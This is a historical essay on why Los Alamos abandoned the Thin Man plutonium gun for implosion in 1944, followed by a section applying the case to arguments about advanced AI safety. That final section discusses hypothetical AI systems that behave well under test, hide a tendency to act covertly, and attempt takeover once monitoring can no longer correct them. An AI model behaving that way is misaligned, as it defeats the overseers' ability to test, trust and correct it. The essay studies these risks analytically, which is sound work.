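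### A faster gun or a shorter stay in the reactor

Los Alamos tried to save the gun. Bacher recalls that people at first put a lot of work into two ideas: assembling the plutonium faster and using plutonium that had spent less time in the reactor. It became clear only gradually that neither would solve the problem.

The gun's projectile speed of 3,000 feet per second was already at the practical limit. To offset a tenfold rise in the neutron background, the projectile would have had to travel at 30,000 feet per second. *Technical Review to August 1944* gives no figure for the required speed, but concludes that it was much greater than the plutonium gun could reach.

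Shorter exposure could in principle have solved the problem, but it would have reduced the plutonium in each ton of uranium in the same proportion as the share of Pu-240. To cut that share to a tenth of its value, Hanford would have had to irradiate and dissolve about ten times as much uranium for every gram of plutonium. Its builders had planned the chemical plants for uranium that contained much more plutonium.

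A modest reduction in exposure would not have been enough either, since even Clinton's lightly exposed plutonium had caused the alarm. Doubling the gun's speed and halving the plutonium's exposure would together have cut the number of dangerous neutrons to about a quarter, but Hanford's plutonium would have needed a several-hundredfold improvement to stay within the 1943 limit.

### Removing the Pu-240

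According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, the only real alternative to abandoning the gun was to separate the two isotopes. That would have required "another major investment in separation plant", and the project could hardly have completed one in time to use the bomb in the war.

Separating Pu-240 from Pu-239 would have been harder than separating the isotopes of uranium. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* describes the electromagnetic method used for uranium, in which atoms of the lighter isotope follow a more sharply curved path and land in a separate receiver. One pass did not make the uranium pure enough, so the plant had to feed the collected material through a second stage. The uranium isotopes differ by three units of mass, but Pu-239 and Pu-240 differ by only one, so their paths in the same kind of machine would be only about a third as far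 apart.

The people who had experience building isotope separation plants were also having trouble with their existing uranium plants. Gosling writes that there was "an element of desperation" in decisions on 4 July, when Groves met the Oak Ridge contractors to consider expanding the electromagnetic plant. Confidence in gaseous diffusion, the other main method for uranium, was so low that even the British had given up on it. A plutonium separation plant would have competed with the uranium plants for engineers and equipment, and would have had to handle a poisonous metal that chemists were only beginning to work with in quantity.

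### Uranium alone

The project could also have given up on plutonium and built only uranium guns. The laboratory kept the uranium gun, which was the safest design available, but the supply of enriched uranium was a problem. Bacher recalls that making bombs from it would have been very slow, and that in the spring of 1944 nobody knew the production rate well. The physicist Norman Ramsey warned, in a memorandum quoted in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, that uranium bombs would become available so seldom that "their military effectiveness will probably be relatively small".

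On 7 August, Groves gave a new forecast to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. According to the Department of Energy, Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of that year. He also offered small implosion bombs, using uranium or plutonium, in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The plutonium gun had been a shortcut, and without it the government had to revise the delivery estimates that Vannevar Bush, who directed its wartime research, had given the President in 1943.

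Hanford made a uranium-only programme still harder to accept. The project had spent heavily on the site, and on 5 July Compton's council expected the first reactor there to start early in August. Without a plutonium gun, Hanford's plutonium would be useless in the war unless implosion worked. Bacher considered the situation serious because of both the slow supply of uranium and the money already spent on plutonium.

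A good reason to continue with plutonium was that Hanford was nearly ready to supply it, while enriched uranium was scarce and its supply uncertain. The money already spent did not in itself justify continuing, since the project could not recover it by building more. Implosion could use either plutonium or enriched uranium and needed less material for each bomb. It was much less likely to work than the uranium gun, but if it did, the project could build more than an occasional bomb.

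Work at Hanford continued after the July decision because the project had given up only one way of using plutonium and still wanted the material. When Compton told his council that the purity programme was ending, Fermi remarked that anyone planning new reactors would have to take the finding into account. Seaborg's chemists went on improving the process for extracting Hanford's plutonium.

### How good was the evidence?

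On 17 July the case against the gun still rested on fission counts, because nobody had yet detected Pu-240 by its mass. The Metallurgical Laboratory had, however, used a mass spectrometer to show the same kind of change in another element. Its report for June, issued on the day of the Board's meeting, described samarium from the Clinton reactor that had gained samarium-150 and lost a corresponding amount of samarium-149. This was direct evidence that neutrons in a reactor could change an element's mixture of isotopes, but it did not show how often Pu-240 fissioned.

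The gun could have been saved if the extra fissions had come from an element other than plutonium, because chemists could have removed that element. This was plausible, since new heavy elements were just being discovered. Also on 17 July, two of Seaborg's colleagues, Ralph James and Albert Ghiorso, concluded that a sample of plutonium bombarded with helium ions contained a trace of element 95 or 96. Segrè's group had not yet measured how often either element fissioned.

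There were good reasons to doubt that the fissions came from a removable impurity. Chicago chemists had purified the Clinton plutonium before Segrè's group counted it, which should have removed most foreign elements. Lightly irradiated plutonium should also have contained extremely little of elements 95 and 96. An impurity had not been ruled out in July, but that possibility was a poor reason to continue with the gun.

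The extrapolation to Hanford left a wide margin for error, and the consequences of a mistake also favoured cancellation. If the physicists were wrong about Pu-240, the laboratory could return to the plutonium gun, because its engineers had already proved the high-velocity gun and were still working on the uranium gun. But if they were right and the laboratory continued with the gun, it would lose months of work on implosion that it could not recover. The evidence was therefore strong enough to justify cancellation, despite a little doubt about the cause of the fissions.

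### Did Los Alamos wait too long?

The first reactor plutonium had reached Los Alamos on 5 April, 103 days before the meeting in Chicago. *Technical Review to August 1944* places its arrival in the summer, which makes the response look quicker than it was.

Some of the delay was unavoidable. If the early samples resembled the Clinton plutonium of October, with a fission every few days, Segrè's group could have been fairly sure by early May that the rate was high. The group would have needed longer if the first samples had received less exposure. The physicists then had to find the cause, and they spent some of the remaining time looking for a way to keep the gun. In mid-June Kenneth Bainbridge, who later directed the first nuclear test, was already asking for maps of possible test sites.

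Three months was a reasonable time to check a result that would overturn the laboratory's main plan. The secrecy is harder to defend, because while Los Alamos was checking, chemists in Chicago kept working towards a level of purity that might soon not be needed. Groves could have warned Compton privately in May, even if he did not want to stop the purification work until the evidence was firmer.

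The Chicago chemists were measuring neutrons, but they had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. On 5 July Seaborg's group heard that three samples of plutonium metal had emitted between 10,000 and 23,000 neutrons per gram per minute. If the samples were like the Clinton plutonium of October, only about 20 per gram per minute would have come from spontaneous fission. Neutrons from light impurities would have hidden these until the chemists had removed nearly all of the impurities.

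The first plutonium from Hanford did not reach Los Alamos until February 1945, nearly seven months after the decision to cancel the gun. The laboratory tested its implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the meeting in Chicago. If it had waited for a sample of Hanford's plutonium before giving implosion priority, it would have used up more than half of that year.

### The mood at Los Alamos

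Bacher denied that there had been a panic, but he thought that calling the situation a series of problems was a complete understatement. The laboratory had to return to implosion, which it had set aside in 1943 as too difficult. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes implosion as "the only real hope", but one with poor prospects on the evidence at the time. The same account acknowledges that gloom was a fair description of the atmosphere in the spring and summer of 1944. The admission is notable in an official history, because Hawkins and colleagues explain in the preface that such a record has to leave out many subjective factors.

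In May the laboratory started a small reactor called the Water Boiler, which ran on enriched uranium dissolved in water. The theorists had predicted almost exactly how much uranium it would need. They admitted that the match was partly luck, but the prediction raised their standing in the laboratory at a time when implosion depended heavily on theory.

Oppenheimer may have considered resigning in the spring of 1944. The narrator of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The "Gadget"* says he did, because it seemed impossible to design a working plutonium bomb in time for the war. But the narrator cites no letter or witness, and in the same recording Oppenheimer describes implosion as the most difficult set of problems without mentioning resignation. The story is plausible, but much less certain than his instruction of 20 July to give implosion all possible priority.

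## How was Los Alamos able to turn to implosion?

Los Alamos could turn to implosion in July 1944 because its staff had already worked on it for fifteen months, the last nine in earnest. They had no working design, but they had test sites, instruments and people who knew the difficulties, and Oppenheimer could add staff from the plutonium gun project.

Implosion has to push plutonium inward from every side at once. It was attractive because its speed leaves a stray neutron less time to start the chain reaction early, but it is hard to do evenly. If one part of the metal moves ahead of the rest, the explosion distorts the plutonium instead of bringing it together properly.

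### Neddermeyer's small group

After the planning conference of April 1943, Seth Neddermeyer visited the Explosives Research Laboratory at Bruceton, Pennsylvania, to learn how to experiment with explosives. The staff there fired a first implosion test for him, which encouraged him. On 4 July his group ran its first tests at Los Alamos, in a dry streambed on the mesa south of the laboratory.

The group stayed small. According to the Department of Energy, William Parsons, who ran the ordnance division, gave implosion a low priority because the gun seemed simple and practical. He and Neddermeyer also did not get along. *Technical Review to August 1944* describes implosion as a "dark horse" that did not at first get support in proportion to its difficulties. People at the laboratory had already thought of using more explosive to make the assembly faster, but they put the idea off because they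 had no way to observe the result.

### Von Neumann's proposal

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on explosive charges for piercing armour, revived the idea of implosion in the autumn of 1943. The Department of Energy dates his visit to Los Alamos to late in the year, but he was already urging it in September, when the physicist Norman Ramsey first arrived there. He argued that a much more powerful explosion would assemble the material fast enough to prevent predetonation. Rough calculations then suggested that this could work even with impure material. If he was right, each bomb would need less plutonium, the first could be ready sooner, and the chemists would not have to make the metal extremely pure.

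Implosion's tolerance of impure plutonium turned out to be its most important advantage. In 1943 this mattered because purifying plutonium was a hard chemical problem. But a stray neutron has the same effect whether it comes from a light impurity or from Pu-240, so implosion could also tolerate a good deal of Pu-240. Los Alamos had begun to strengthen its work on implosion, its only remedy for Pu-240, months before it had any reactor plutonium to measure.

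On 28 October the governing board reviewed the work on implosion and decided to pursue it more vigorously. But the official historians thought that its actual priority rose only gradually, as new people arrived and the organization grew stronger, because the ordnance engineers had built their work around the gun and "could not be redirected overnight". George Kistiakowsky, a Ukrainian-born explosives specialist, began as a consultant that autumn and joined the staff in February 1944 as Parsons's deputy for implosion.

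The group in charge of delivering the bombs was quicker to prepare for both methods. In the autumn of 1943 it chose one outer shape for the gun bomb and another for the implosion bomb, so that the air force could modify a B-29 to carry either. When crews dropped dummy bombs in March 1944, the gun shape, called Thin Man, flew steadily, but the implosion shape, called Fat Man, swung violently. In June, a month before the project gave up Thin Man, the group found a change to the tail that steadied Fat Man.

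### Bad news in the spring of 1944

The larger effort soon showed how hard implosion was. Theorists had assumed a perfectly even push from all sides. The experimenters could only approximate this and hoped the difference would not matter. Their first successful photographs of imploding metal showed serious asymmetries, with jets moving ahead of the main mass. Some colleagues wondered whether the jets were optical illusions.

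Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, a study of these experiments, conclude that the laboratory lacked adequate theory and instruments and had no existing organization for the work. The official history supports this. The equations were too difficult to solve by hand, and an early attempt to simplify them gave results that nobody could interpret. The theorists got help from IBM punched-card machines, which arrived in early April. They had originally ordered the machines to calculate critical masses for odd-shaped pieces of bomb material.

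The experimenters had to record what happened inside an explosion and time it to about a millionth of a second. Their methods did not give regular, reliable results until the summer. They were also short of explosive charges. The plant meant to supply the charges was due to be in full operation in April but did not run steadily until August. The laboratory could find hardly anyone with experience of such work, so soldiers staffed the plant, some with a little training in chemistry and others with no relevant skill.

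Engineering also suffered. Engineers normally expect test results to make a design more definite, but each new result on implosion added alternatives and complications. P. Esterline, who led the engineering group, resigned in April and pointed out that implosion now needed more coordination than one group could provide.

In a memorandum of 16 February 1944, which Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 1983, Oppenheimer decided to plan a nuclear test of implosion "because of the incompleteness of our knowledge". No laboratory could reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside the bomb. Edward Teller argued for tests that would release very little energy, but Oppenheimer doubted that anyone could predict or interpret their results. Preparations for a test began in March, before any reactor plutonium reached Los Alamos, so the decision to test was not a response to Pu-240.

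By July 1944, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, there was "not a single experimental result" that gave good reason to believe in a plutonium bomb. The laboratory could no longer use the gun, although it worked mechanically, and the remaining method, implosion, had so far failed to produce an even collapse in any serious test.

### The reorganization of August 1944

The laboratory's structure had developed around making guns. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, another part of the official history, describes that structure as "stretched, but not broken" by the first implosion work. In August Oppenheimer moved implosion from the ordnance division to two new divisions.

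Robert Bacher led G Division (for "gadget", the code word for the bomb), which studied how an implosion behaves and specified the nuclear parts of the weapon. Its groups came from the Physics Division and from ordnance. Kistiakowsky led X Division, formed from ordnance groups, which worked on the explosives and took over the established methods of observing implosions. Robert Wilson kept the rest of the physicists in a division renamed the Research Division. Parsons remained responsible for the uranium gun and for the final design and delivery of the weapons. Enrico Fermi moved from Chicago in September to head another division, and he and Parsons became associate directors.

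Hans Bethe's theorists and the chemists stayed in their old divisions, but much of their work changed. Bethe assigned theoretical groups to particular experimental groups, and the theorists attended those groups' meetings and answered their questions. One person now ran the machine shops that had served the ordnance engineers and the physicists separately.

Abandoning the plutonium gun freed a number of chemists and physicists. The implosion programme absorbed them easily but still needed more staff. Bacher and two colleagues went on recruiting trips to the project's other sites and returned with scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and technically trained soldiers from New York. Housing limited how many could come, and the laboratory offered machinists a bonus if they left their families behind.

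Oppenheimer acknowledged that the new structure might not be enough. In his 14 August directive to Bacher, he wrote that by accepting the post Bacher was "in no way assuring me" that the work could succeed in the time the war allowed. On that date the laboratory had no approved design for either the explosive or the mechanical parts.

The two new divisions were each working on half of the same problem, and both had to reach agreement with Parsons, who was responsible for a weapon that could be manufactured. In September Parsons asked for clearer authority. Oppenheimer replied that he could not delegate authority he did not have himself, because decisions depended on the scientists who had to carry them out. As a result, the laboratory had many committees. A new technical board soon stopped meeting as more specialized bodies took over its work. In March 1945 the laboratory set up the Cowpuncher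 Committee to "ride herd on" implosion and keep it on schedule.

### Losses and salvage

The laboratory gave up less than the cancellation of a main programme might suggest:

| Part of the plutonium gun programme | What became of it |
|---|---|
| High-velocity gun | Lost, just after it had passed its tests |
| Firing range, instruments and test methods | Kept for the uranium gun |
| Ways of purifying plutonium and making the metal | Kept, with some steps simplified |
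| Research on detecting ever smaller traces of impurities | Stopped in August 1944 |
| Coordination of purification work among the project's sites | Ended |
| B-29 with joined bomb bays for a 17-foot bomb | No longer needed |

The gun group had practised with a three-inch naval anti-aircraft gun since September 1943, so it had a settled routine when the first special tubes arrived in March 1944. That month it also ordered three slower guns for uranium. The engineers could apply what they had learned on the harder plutonium gun to the easier uranium one, as the laboratory had hoped in 1943. They then tested every component of the uranium bomb, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* describes its odds of failing as astronomically small.

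The chemists had almost reached the purity that the plutonium gun required when the laboratory told them that it no longer needed plutonium that pure. Some of their work was still useful. They had worked out the first stage of purification in nearly final form, along with ways of recovering plutonium from scraps and residues, and implosion needed both. The metallurgists could now be sure of meeting the lower purity standard, and could use simpler methods to do it.

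For a month Oppenheimer also kept open the possibility of returning to the plutonium gun. On 18 July, the day after the meeting in Chicago, he wrote to Groves that the results on spontaneous fission were new and that the physicists might have misinterpreted them. He proposed to start closing down the purification work and the gun at once, but so that the project could resume them at any time in the next month without losing more than a month. Until then it should not permanently lose any essential person or installation. The letter appears in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a management scholar's study of the Manhattan Project. The new divisions formally began work on 14 August, when the month was nearly over.

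### Did a deliberate hedge save the plutonium programme?

Lenfle presents implosion as a planned backup. In this account, Oppenheimer and Groves decided at the outset that plutonium was too uncertain to rely on one design, so they gave the gun first priority, implosion second, and a fusion bomb a distant third. The documents partly support this. In April 1943 Neddermeyer's colleagues let him study implosion in case the gun failed, but they gave him few people, and the official historians judged that his support fell well short of what the problem required.

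The large increase in implosion work came after October 1943 and had a different motive. *Technical Review to August 1944* attributes it to von Neumann's argument and the calculations that followed, which convinced people that implosion had advantages of its own and was worth a great deal of effort. If the laboratory had valued implosion only as insurance, it would have had little reason to expand the work while the gun was doing well. The hedge of April 1943 kept implosion under study and gave von Neumann a working group to persuade, but the programme that Oppenheimer could build on in July 1944 owed more to the hope of a better bomb.

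The test of July 1945 came 627 days after the board's decision. If the laboratory had begun serious work on implosion only on 17 July 1944 and taken just as long, it would have been ready for a test in early April 1946, some seven months after Japan surrendered. This probably exaggerates the time the early work saved, since implosion grew slowly at first and a laboratory in a crisis would have moved faster. But even a delay of three or four months would have meant no plutonium bomb during the war.

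A small calculation shows both the value of a backup and its limits. Suppose that at the start of 1944 the plutonium gun had four chances in five of working and implosion one in four. (These odds are invented.) With the gun alone, the risk of having no plutonium bomb is 20 per cent. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, the risk with both is

0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15 per cent.

If extra staff could double implosion's chances to one in two, they would lower the overall risk of failure from 15 per cent to 10 while the gun still looked good, and from 75 per cent to 50 once it had failed. In percentage points, the second reduction is five times as large as the first. This is a fair defence of the laboratory's slowness before July 1944 and of how quickly Oppenheimer moved people afterwards. It also explains the gloom of that summer, because losing the gun raised the risk from 15 per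 cent to 75 even with implosion as a backup.

Implosion was a good backup because it did not share the weakness that defeated the gun, which was its vulnerability to stray neutrons. Implosion's short assembly time protected it against them, and the laboratory's staff had valued it for that speed from the beginning. A second type of gun would have been easier to develop, but it would have failed for the same reason as the first. The gun group had looked at double guns in 1943 and dropped them.

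### What management research adds

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used the Manhattan Project as an example of how to manage research. According to Lenfle, Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that when nobody can tell which design is best and time is short, it can be worthwhile to start several and drop the weaker ones as estimates improve. Early studies are cheap compared with full development. Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) gives three reasons for such a strategy: it yields better information for the decision, keeps options open and guards against an unsatisfactory result.

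Neddermeyer's group fits the first half of Nelson's advice, as a cheap study of an uncertain idea. The second half, dropping the weaker design once estimates improve, fits badly. By the spring of 1944 the improved estimates favoured the gun. Engineers were close to proving it, while each new photograph made implosion look worse. Following Nelson's advice then would have meant dropping implosion a few months before it became the only design left. The laboratory kept it because its potential gains were so large. The estimates used in applying Nelson's advice may all rest on one untested assumption, which in this case was that reactor plutonium would resemble the cyclotron samples.

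Lenfle criticizes this literature for treating parallel work as a choice of one design from a fixed list. The managers of the Manhattan Project also moved resources from one design to another, as Oppenheimer did in August 1944. They added a method late, when Groves built a plant that separated uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, and they combined rival methods by feeding the slightly enriched uranium from that plant into the others. The turn to implosion was a shift of resources, and it was possible because gun designers, chemists and implosion physicists already worked in one laboratory under one director.

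The change at Los Alamos was less sudden than in Lenfle's account, which divides the project into pure competition up to the middle of 1944 and flexible management after the crisis. Implosion had begun to draw people and money in the autumn of 1943, and according to the official history it had caught up with the gun in priority by the end of that year, so the crisis sped up a shift that was already under way.

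The case is also a weak basis for general rules. Nelson and Lenfle both chose it for its fame, which came from its success. Projects in which the backup also failed, or took too many staff from the main design, are less likely to become textbook examples. Lenfle accepts that the project had almost unlimited resources but does not think this limits the findings. That is hard to accept in full, since few organizations could afford to pursue two bomb designs and several ways of enriching uranium at once. A later paper by Lenfle and two colleagues, *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, makes a narrower claim. It compares the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the US Navy's programme to build a submarine-launched missile, and finds that Polaris relied on close control of the design process, whereas the Manhattan Project explored different solutions simultaneously. Polaris also succeeded,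 so parallel exploration was not the only way to succeed, even among large weapons programmes.

Los Alamos itself gave up some options along the way. In September 1944 it suspended its experimental work on liquid deuterium, begun for the fusion bomb. In April 1945, with time running out, it settled on one implosion design and dropped the alternatives. The California Institute of Technology, which had joined the work the previous autumn, took on a standby programme in case that design failed.

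On 16 July 1945 the laboratory successfully tested a full-scale implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three weeks later the US Army Air Forces dropped the uranium gun bomb, which had never been tested at full scale, on Hiroshima.

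## What argument about advanced AI does the case support?

The Thin Man case supports a limited argument that good test results from weak AI systems are poor evidence about dangers that only stronger systems pose. The argument has four steps.

1. Most evidence that a powerful AI system will be safe comes from weaker systems, or from tests that cover only part of what the system will do.
2. The process that makes a system more powerful can also give it properties that the weaker systems lacked, or had too faintly for the tests to detect.
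3. Some of these properties may cause harm only when people can no longer correct the failure.
4. Good results from the weaker systems are therefore weak evidence that the powerful one is safe in these respects.

Thin Man is a clear example of the second step, because the longer exposure that yielded more plutonium also produced Pu-240. The case does not support the third step, because Los Alamos found the fault in time and changed the design. Reasons to accept that step have to come from AI itself.

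Bayes' rule gives "weak evidence" an exact meaning. After a good test result,

new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of a good result if the danger is real ÷ chance of a good result if it is not)

Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent and that the test never gives a false alarm. A good result cuts the risk to 2.4 per cent if the test would detect a real danger nine times in ten, but only to 19 per cent if it would detect the danger one time in twenty. Segrè's counts on cyclotron-made plutonium were close to useless as a test for the danger, because the samples held so little Pu-240 that the counts would have been almost the same whether its fission rate was low or high.

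### Lessons that others have drawn

At least two writers have applied the plutonium episode to AI, and they drew other lessons from it. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote a history of the bomb, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), for people developing AI and other technologies that could change the world. He considers it lucky that the laboratory had already thought of implosion when it discovered the problem. In a footnote, he suggests that ignorance may even have helped, because physicists who foresaw the problem accurately might have given up on plutonium. That is plausible, since a milder scare over impurities in 1942 was enough to bring in a review committee. But ignorance did little harm only because it ended more than a year before the first bomb test, so a developer who might discover a fault too late doesn't have the same reason to welcome it.

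*The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project*, an essay from the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, concludes that the hard problems of a new technology are impossible to predict from a distance, so "you have to build". Its example is that nobody starting out in 1942 foresaw the plutonium crisis. This overlooks Seaborg's notebook entry of November 1942 and the warning he says he gave the following March. The case does support the weaker claim that some building was necessary, because nobody could tell how bad the problem was until a reactor had made some plutonium. A pilot reactor was enough for that, and Hanford did not have to run first.

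Neither Ord nor the firm compares the cyclotron samples with tests of weak AI systems, so that comparison cannot borrow any authority from them.

### Only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a much broader argument. An online exchange about the book, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reproduces the central passages. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when a superintelligence exists. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people, and it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". They argue that developers have to make AI safe Before, with methods that keep working After, because a failure then would leave nobody to try again.

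Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country after a trial run as mock dictator of a town. The trial is a poor test because the townspeople can still throw Bob out. Similarly, an AI with no realistic chance of taking over has little reason to try, whether or not it would try if it had one.

Developers could fake the opportunity and watch what the AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know that the fake produces the same state of mind as a real opportunity. Nobody could test that theory under a real opportunity beforehand. The AI might also build successors that work differently from anything the developers had studied.

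In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky accepts the common objection that developers can learn from earlier systems, but doubts that they will learn enough. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers had experience with earlier probes, a good understanding of the physics, and vacuum chambers for testing. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. This is a closer parallel to Pu-240 than Yudkowsky's military examples, because in both cases something harmful built up over a longer exposure than the tests had covered.

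Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a first attempt can succeed. Their example in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, is Fermi's first reactor in December 1942. Fermi announced in advance that pulling a control rod out another 12 inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold. Fermi could predict this because he understood the reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers lack any comparable understanding of their systems.

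### Correction along the way

Other researchers expect developers to find and fix problems as AI gradually improves. The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes three of them. Paul Christiano expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" (alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to respond. Joe Carlsmith points out that people still learn from failures that don't cause extinction. One participant concluded that the real disagreement is over how much of what developers learn from weaker systems carries over to the dangerous ones.

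An alignment researcher makes a fuller case in *A non-review*. Each AI system in a series is somewhat more capable than the last, and people gradually give these systems more responsibility, as they would an intern who becomes a junior worker and then a manager. A tendency to act covertly would also change gradually between models. To take everyone by surprise, a model would have to hide this tendency perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and then leave it to a later generation to act. The researcher thinks this is very unlikely, and expects that if people fail, they will have had "many shots and missed them all".

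A critic in the same exchange replied that developers might fix every failure they see and still miss the one that appears only when a takeover could succeed. That moment would be the real test of their monitoring, and they could not improve the monitoring and run the test again.

A calculation shows what divides them. Suppose that each of ten generations has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a dangerous tendency. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is

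0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent.

If all ten tests miss the problem for the same reason, for instance because none gave the AI a real opportunity to take over, the tenth good result adds nothing to the first. Los Alamos would have had the same trouble if it had tested more cyclotron plutonium. The researcher is betting, roughly, that the tests would miss the problem for different reasons, and the critic thinks they would more likely miss it for the same one.

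The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on how organizations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system must perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important.

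Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Defences outside the model, such as better computer security, can limit the damage from any deception the developers miss.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes two assumptions behind this: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that controlling it is enough without aligning it. The first matters because trust can grow through small tasks only if people have time to learn from one level of responsibility before granting the next.

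Narayanan and Kapoor also describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements. Pu-240 was a speculative risk by this definition in 1943. Its fission rate was fixed but unmeasured, and measurement later showed that it was too high for the gun to work. Speculative risks are worth investigating early, and the label does not imply that they are small.

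### How the parts correspond

| Plutonium, 1943–1945 | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclotron sample | A weak model, or a test with no real opportunity to do harm | Good, if the dangerous property is absent or too faint to detect |
| Pilot reactor at Clinton | A stronger model in limited use | Good, if it already shows some of the property |
| Production reactors at Hanford | A system that people may be unable to stop | Poor, because Los Alamos could still change the bomb |
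| Neutron capture, a known mechanism | A theory of how training produces an AI's goals | Poor, because no theory of AI is nearly as precise |
| Implosion, the standby design | Safeguards that do not depend on the model's test results | Partial |

Clinton's plutonium is the most useful part of this comparison because it shows that a small sample can reveal a full-scale problem. Unlike the cyclotron's plutonium, it contained enough Pu-240 to measure, so physicists could extrapolate from it to Hanford. Supporters of gradual correction in effect claim that present AI systems are like Clinton plutonium, while Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, for the property that matters most, they are like cyclotron plutonium. The history cannot settle which is right, but it suggests asking of any safety test whether the smaller system would already show the dangerous property if the full-scale system were going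 to have it.

The case also weakens one argument for optimism, that a property which grows gradually will have effects that grow gradually too. Pu-240 built up smoothly, but the gun's reliability would not have declined in proportion, as the earlier predetonation figures illustrate. The effects of a gradually growing property can therefore go from tolerable to disastrous within a fairly narrow range. Gradual growth helped Los Alamos because Segrè's group measured a sample in which Pu-240 had only partly built up.

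The best counterpart to a backup like implosion may be what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and screening orders for synthetic biology. These measures are aimed at people who misuse AI, but the 2025 essay argues that such defences would also help against misaligned AI. They work even if tests of the model are misleading, so, like implosion, they do not share the main plan's weakness.

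Yudkowsky would answer that a backup is part of the single attempt, not a second one. His example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which engineers designed to accept software updates from Earth so they could correct faults. In 1982 an update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The point is fair, but it applies to every precaution. Implosion did not guarantee that the plutonium programme would succeed either, and the programme was still far better off with it.

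### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers have some advantages over Los Alamos. Segrè's group had no reactor plutonium until April 1944, while AI developers have a long series of models between the weakest and the strongest. They can also run the same model many times and examine its internals. They work more openly, too. Groves's secrecy kept even Compton from hearing the news about Clinton's plutonium, whereas Ord expects AI to involve many companies and perhaps open academic work. Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still object that the series of safe tests ends before the first system able to take over.

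Having many developers also makes it harder to stop development. Groves and Oppenheimer could end work on the plutonium gun because they controlled the whole programme. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match the leading AI systems within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They offer this as a reason not to rely on restrictions. Their argument also implies that a developer who finds a serious fault and stops may not prevent others from building a system with the same fault.

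Plutonium was much easier to understand than AI systems are. Physicists in 1943 mainly lacked one number, the fission rate of Pu-240. Misbehaviour in an AI system may have many causes, and no single measurement would reveal them all. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had recipes that worked but did not know why. A defender of gradual correction can reply that people can sometimes notice trouble without a theory. A physicist who had never heard of Pu-240 would still have found the fission counts from Clinton's plutonium alarming, but would have had more trouble predicting the counts from Hanford's.

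Plutonium also fissions at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested or that misbehaviour would not succeed. Yudkowsky compares such tests to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a dishonest person can repay the ten and wait for the billion. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that developers can inspect an AI's internals. How much this helps depends on how well developers can interpret what they find, and Yudkowsky and Soares think present knowledge is weakest there.

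The largest difference is in the consequences of failure. A plutonium gun that fizzled would have wasted scarce material and months of work, but Los Alamos could have built another bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for AI accidents, because the harm falls mainly on the country where the accident happens, so that country has a reason to be careful. This is sensible for accidents whose effects stay local, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that the effects of a misaligned superintelligence would not stay local.

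According to Lawfare's review, their book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The Thin Man case is slightly relevant to the third question, as an example of how early tests can go wrong, and irrelevant to the second.

### One famous case

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes a book for offering too little evidence for the claim in its title. An argument from Thin Man to AI is open to a similar criticism. The episode is well known partly because the small samples misled people, and projects in which small-scale measurements proved right attract less attention.

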